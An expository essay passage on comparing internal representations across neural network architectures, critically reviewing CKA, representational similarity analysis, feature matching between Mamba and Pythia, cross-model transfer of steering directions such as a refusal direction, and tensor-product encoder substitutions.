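Buckner contrasted shallow, uniform, fully connected networks with deep, heterogeneous, sparsely connected ones. Transformers are deep, and they are heterogeneous because they combine attention heads, dense blocks and normalisation. But they are not sparsely connected, because most of the weights in their layers are in the dense blocks and attention can link a position to any earlier one.

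A dense block processes each position separately with the same weights, as a 1 × 1 convolution does. If the block were written as a single matrix for a text of 1,000 tokens, 99.9 per cent of the entries would be zero. Dense blocks are therefore local across positions but not within them, while attention is not local at all.

Full connection was also common in the networks Buckner had in mind. In AlexNet, for example, the fully connected layers hold nearly all the parameters. Depth and heterogeneity therefore distinguish modern networks from those of the 1980s better than sparse connection does, since sparse connection mainly describes convolutional layers.

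### Comparing distances between patterns

The table cannot isolate the effect of wiring because the networks also differ in task, size and training data. Comparing differently wired networks directly requires a method that does not match their units one-to-one. Unit matching failed even for NETtalk's three networks, which shared an architecture, and hidden layers of different sizes have no one-to-one match.

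Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns, a method they developed further in 2000. They wanted to explain how networks with different weights and architectures could represent the same content. The investigator shows both networks the same items, measures the distance between every two patterns within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. The numbers here are invented:

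| | Network 1, two hidden units | Network 2, three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Pear | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Hammer | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) |
| Distance from apple to pear | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Distance from apple to hammer | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Distance from pear to hammer | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If dᵢ and eᵢ are the distances in the two networks, and d̄ and ē their averages, the correlation is

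r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² Σ(eᵢ − ē)²) ≈ 0.98

Both networks place the pear near the apple and the hammer far away. If we swapped network 2's patterns for the pear and the hammer, the correlation would be −0.98. Three distances are too few to establish much, but 100 items give 4,950 pairwise distances.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, networks trained by backpropagation on the same categorisation task developed similar arrangements in their hidden layers, even when their inputs were coded differently and they had different numbers of hidden units. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they try to match a model's units with recordings from a brain, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a closely related solution in *Representational Similarity Analysis*.

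### Centred kernel alignment

A common measure today is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. Let X be a matrix with a row for each of n items and a column for each unit of one network, and Y the same for the other network. After subtracting each unit's average, the investigator calculates

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be tables of the dot products between every two items' patterns. Then

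CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a network's patterns or scaling them all equally doesn't change it. In the fruit and hammer example, CKA falls from 0.99 to 0.15 after the exchange.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) cite several known weaknesses of CKA. CKA can change when a network's behaviour does not. For example, two rectified units might have the activities (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for four items. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same, but the CKA between the two versions is only 0.71.

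CKA can also be high for unrelated networks when there are few items and many units. If the activities are random and independent, CKA is roughly p/(p + n) for n items and p units in each network, which is 0.95 for 200 items and 4,000 units. The effect is smaller in real networks because their activity varies along fewer dimensions. An investigator can check for it by shuffling the items in one network and measuring how much similarity remains.

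Similar inputs can also raise the score, because two nearly identical questions are likely to produce similar patterns in any network, even an untrained one.

### Language models before and after a "decision"

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained in different ways converge on a shared representation of reality. Usama and Chang tested whether this convergence extends to how language models reach their answers. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning to 16 transformers from 8 families. Their main comparisons cover the 91 possible pairs among 14 of the models.

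Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where the classifier beat chance as the point of decision. CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the difference exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They concluded that the models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

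The numbers support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. A classifier can succeed because a question looks hard, before the model has settled on an answer, so the dividing line may not mark a decision. Usama and Chang made all their recordings at the last token of the prompt, so the later layers were preparing the start of the answer, not working through a solution. Elsewhere, they report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

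Usama and Chang found that models with random weights were more similar to one another (average CKA 0.864) than trained models were (0.612). A high CKA therefore need not come from anything the models learned. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the architecture that all transformers share.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). One would expect the opposite if they were converging on a correct picture of the world. In mathematics, however, they were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76), and in everyday reasoning there was almost no difference.

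Usama and Chang then took a classifier trained on one model's activity and applied it to another model. It predicted whether the second model would succeed with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. They took this as evidence that models share information without using it. But a signal that a question is hard might not affect the answer anyway, so the test is weak evidence about other shared information.

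### Attention heads that share keys and values

In ordinary multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. A layer with 32 heads in groups of four stores 8 sets of keys and values per token instead of 32, which saves memory. Heads in a group can still attend to different positions, but they receive the same value vector from any given position.

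Usama and Chang switched off individual attention heads at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Switching off the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of the answers in the four models they labelled multi-head, and 20 per cent in the two they labelled grouped-query. They inferred that the two designs distribute computation differently, and that findings from multi-head models may not transfer to grouped-query ones.

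Some of the labels appear to be wrong. According to its published specifications, Qwen2.5, which accounts for two of the four "multi-head" models, uses grouped-query attention. The first Gemma 2B model, another of the four, uses multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. That would leave SmolLM2 as the only multi-head model, and grouped-query models would range from 20 to 63 per cent. The models also differ in their number of heads and in their training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of grouped-query attention.

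### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared models that differ more in their wiring. Mamba-130m is a state-space model, which compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size, while Pythia-70m is a transformer. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through both and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the middle of each, which gave 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

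Nagaraj and colleagues compared Mamba features with Pythia features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They matched each Mamba feature to the most similar Pythia feature and called it aligned if the similarity was above 0.35. 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features were aligned. They saw this as preliminary support for the idea that the structure of language, not the architecture, determines what a model represents.

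The percentage depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose after seeing that the best matches all scored between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.41 means both are active on only about 580 of the same tokens.

They also did not measure how high the score would be by chance. Two independent features that are each active on a fraction f of the tokens have an expected similarity of about

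f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

This is 0.005 if f is 0.01, but 0.33 if f is 0.5. The scores are therefore impressive only if the features are rarely active. Pythia's larger set of features also gave each Mamba feature more chances of a good match.

The unequal sets also weaken the study's main example of a difference between the models. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggested that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated details, but they acknowledged that an autoencoder with fewer features may have to combine them even if the model does not.

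### Carrying a direction from one model to another

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested similarity between models by intervention. They took a direction that controls behaviour in one model, translated it into a second model and measured whether it still controlled behaviour there. They used 11 transformers from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

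To get the translation, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's residual stream to the second's. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' activities for prompt i, written as rows, the fit minimises

Σ‖xᵢW + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The refusal direction is the average activity for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests. A second kind of direction points from wrong answers to correct ones, and the researchers used it to choose among possible answers. They measured a translated direction's success by its recovery:

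recovery = (effect of translated direction − baseline) / (effect of the model's own direction − baseline)

If a model's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 per cent and the translated one raises them to 60, the recovery is 75 per cent. The results depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, common misconceptions | Correct answers, science |
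|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts from the task | 102% | 98% | 88% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | −6% | −150% |

Negative values mean that answers chosen using the direction were less accurate than the model's answers without it. The refusal figures cover 100 pairs because one model refused too rarely to serve as a target.

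The choice of prompts matters because of the penalty λ. The map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the signal along each direction, where s is the total squared variation of the prompts' activity in that direction. With λ = 1, it keeps 99 per cent if s is 99 but about 1 per cent if s is 0.01. Maths problems hardly vary in how harmful they are, so a map fitted to them nearly erases the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues scored how much of each direction the prompts covered. For refusal, recovery averaged 99 per cent when the score was at least 0.95 and 4 per cent when it was below 0.8.

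The 54 per cent recovered with a map fitted to ordinary questions is stronger evidence that the models are alike than the 102 per cent recovered with a map fitted to harmful and harmless prompts. A map fitted to those prompts in both models can learn to turn the difference between the two groups in one model into the corresponding difference in the other, which requires little more than that both models separate the groups along some direction. The ordinary questions were not chosen to give the map information about refusal, and random directions recovered almost nothing.

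The study also shows that a high CKA between two models does not guarantee that a map fitted to one subject area will work on others. The models' average CKA was 0.84 halfway through their layers, and shuffling the items reduced it to 0.01, so the similarity was not a result of using too few items. Yet a map fitted to one subject area predicted the second model's activity on the other eight worse than a constant average would have.

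### Substituting a formula for an encoder

The most direct test of wiring is to train different architectures on the same task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, using lists of up to six letters. The networks had to copy a list, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its start and end. The architectures were networks without loops or attention, gated recurrent networks, and two types of transformer. The researchers trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture.

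Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into one or more vectors, and a decoder, which produces the answer from them. McCoy and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could replace the encoder. It gives each letter i a vector fᵢ and its position a vector rᵢ, combines each pair with a tensor product (every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other), and adds up the results:

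E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Suppose A is 1, C is 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). If we leave out W and b, "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and "AC" becomes (1, 3). Without the positions, both would be 4.

When the formula described each position by its distance from both ends of the list, the original decoders still produced the whole correct answer at least 97 per cent of the time on average, for every architecture and task. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the decoder has to produce its answer from the substituted vectors. When the formula used only one distance, the distance from the left generally worked better for copying and the distance from the right for reversing, with exceptions in some architectures. For sorting letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter, the formula worked well without any positions.

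In this experiment, different architectures represented lists as vectors of the same general form, and the task strongly influenced which positions mattered. McCoy and colleagues did not try to explain how the encoders produce these vectors. Replacing an encoder with a formula shows what the decoder can use, but the encoders could still calculate the vectors in quite different ways.

### Similar representations, different computations

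This evidence may mean that networks converge on similar representations whatever their wiring, or that similarity measures miss differences in how networks compute their answers. The first interpretation can obscure a distinction that Barez and colleagues make between two kinds of convergence. Strong universality means that networks' representations approach a common form, while weak universality means that networks use the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they represent them differently. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for weak universality better, partly because results from similarity measures have proved fragile.

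Neither kind of convergence implies the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons based on representational similarity can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For example, suppose all the bananas in a set of photographs are yellow and all the plums are purple. A network that sorts them by colour and one that sorts them by shape could have identical distances between their activity patterns. Adding a photograph of a purple banana would distinguish the two networks, so the result of the comparison depends on which images the investigator chooses.

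The same behaviour can come from different computations. To form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, an ordinary transformer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The altered architecture that Olsson and colleagues tested can continue them with only one layer, so someone who looked for a previous-token head in it might find none.

The first reading therefore has reasonable support as a claim about what networks represent when they learn similar tasks from similar data. The best evidence here is McCoy and colleagues' substitutions and the refusal directions translated with ordinary questions. Neither shows that the networks use the same circuits, and Armstrong and colleagues did not try to transfer circuits or sparse-autoencoder features. A finding from one architecture is a useful hypothesis about another, but investigators still have to test it there. Sixteen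 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to rebuild a refusal direction in the new model with 97 per cent of the usual effect, but a circuit has to be traced again through the new model's connections.
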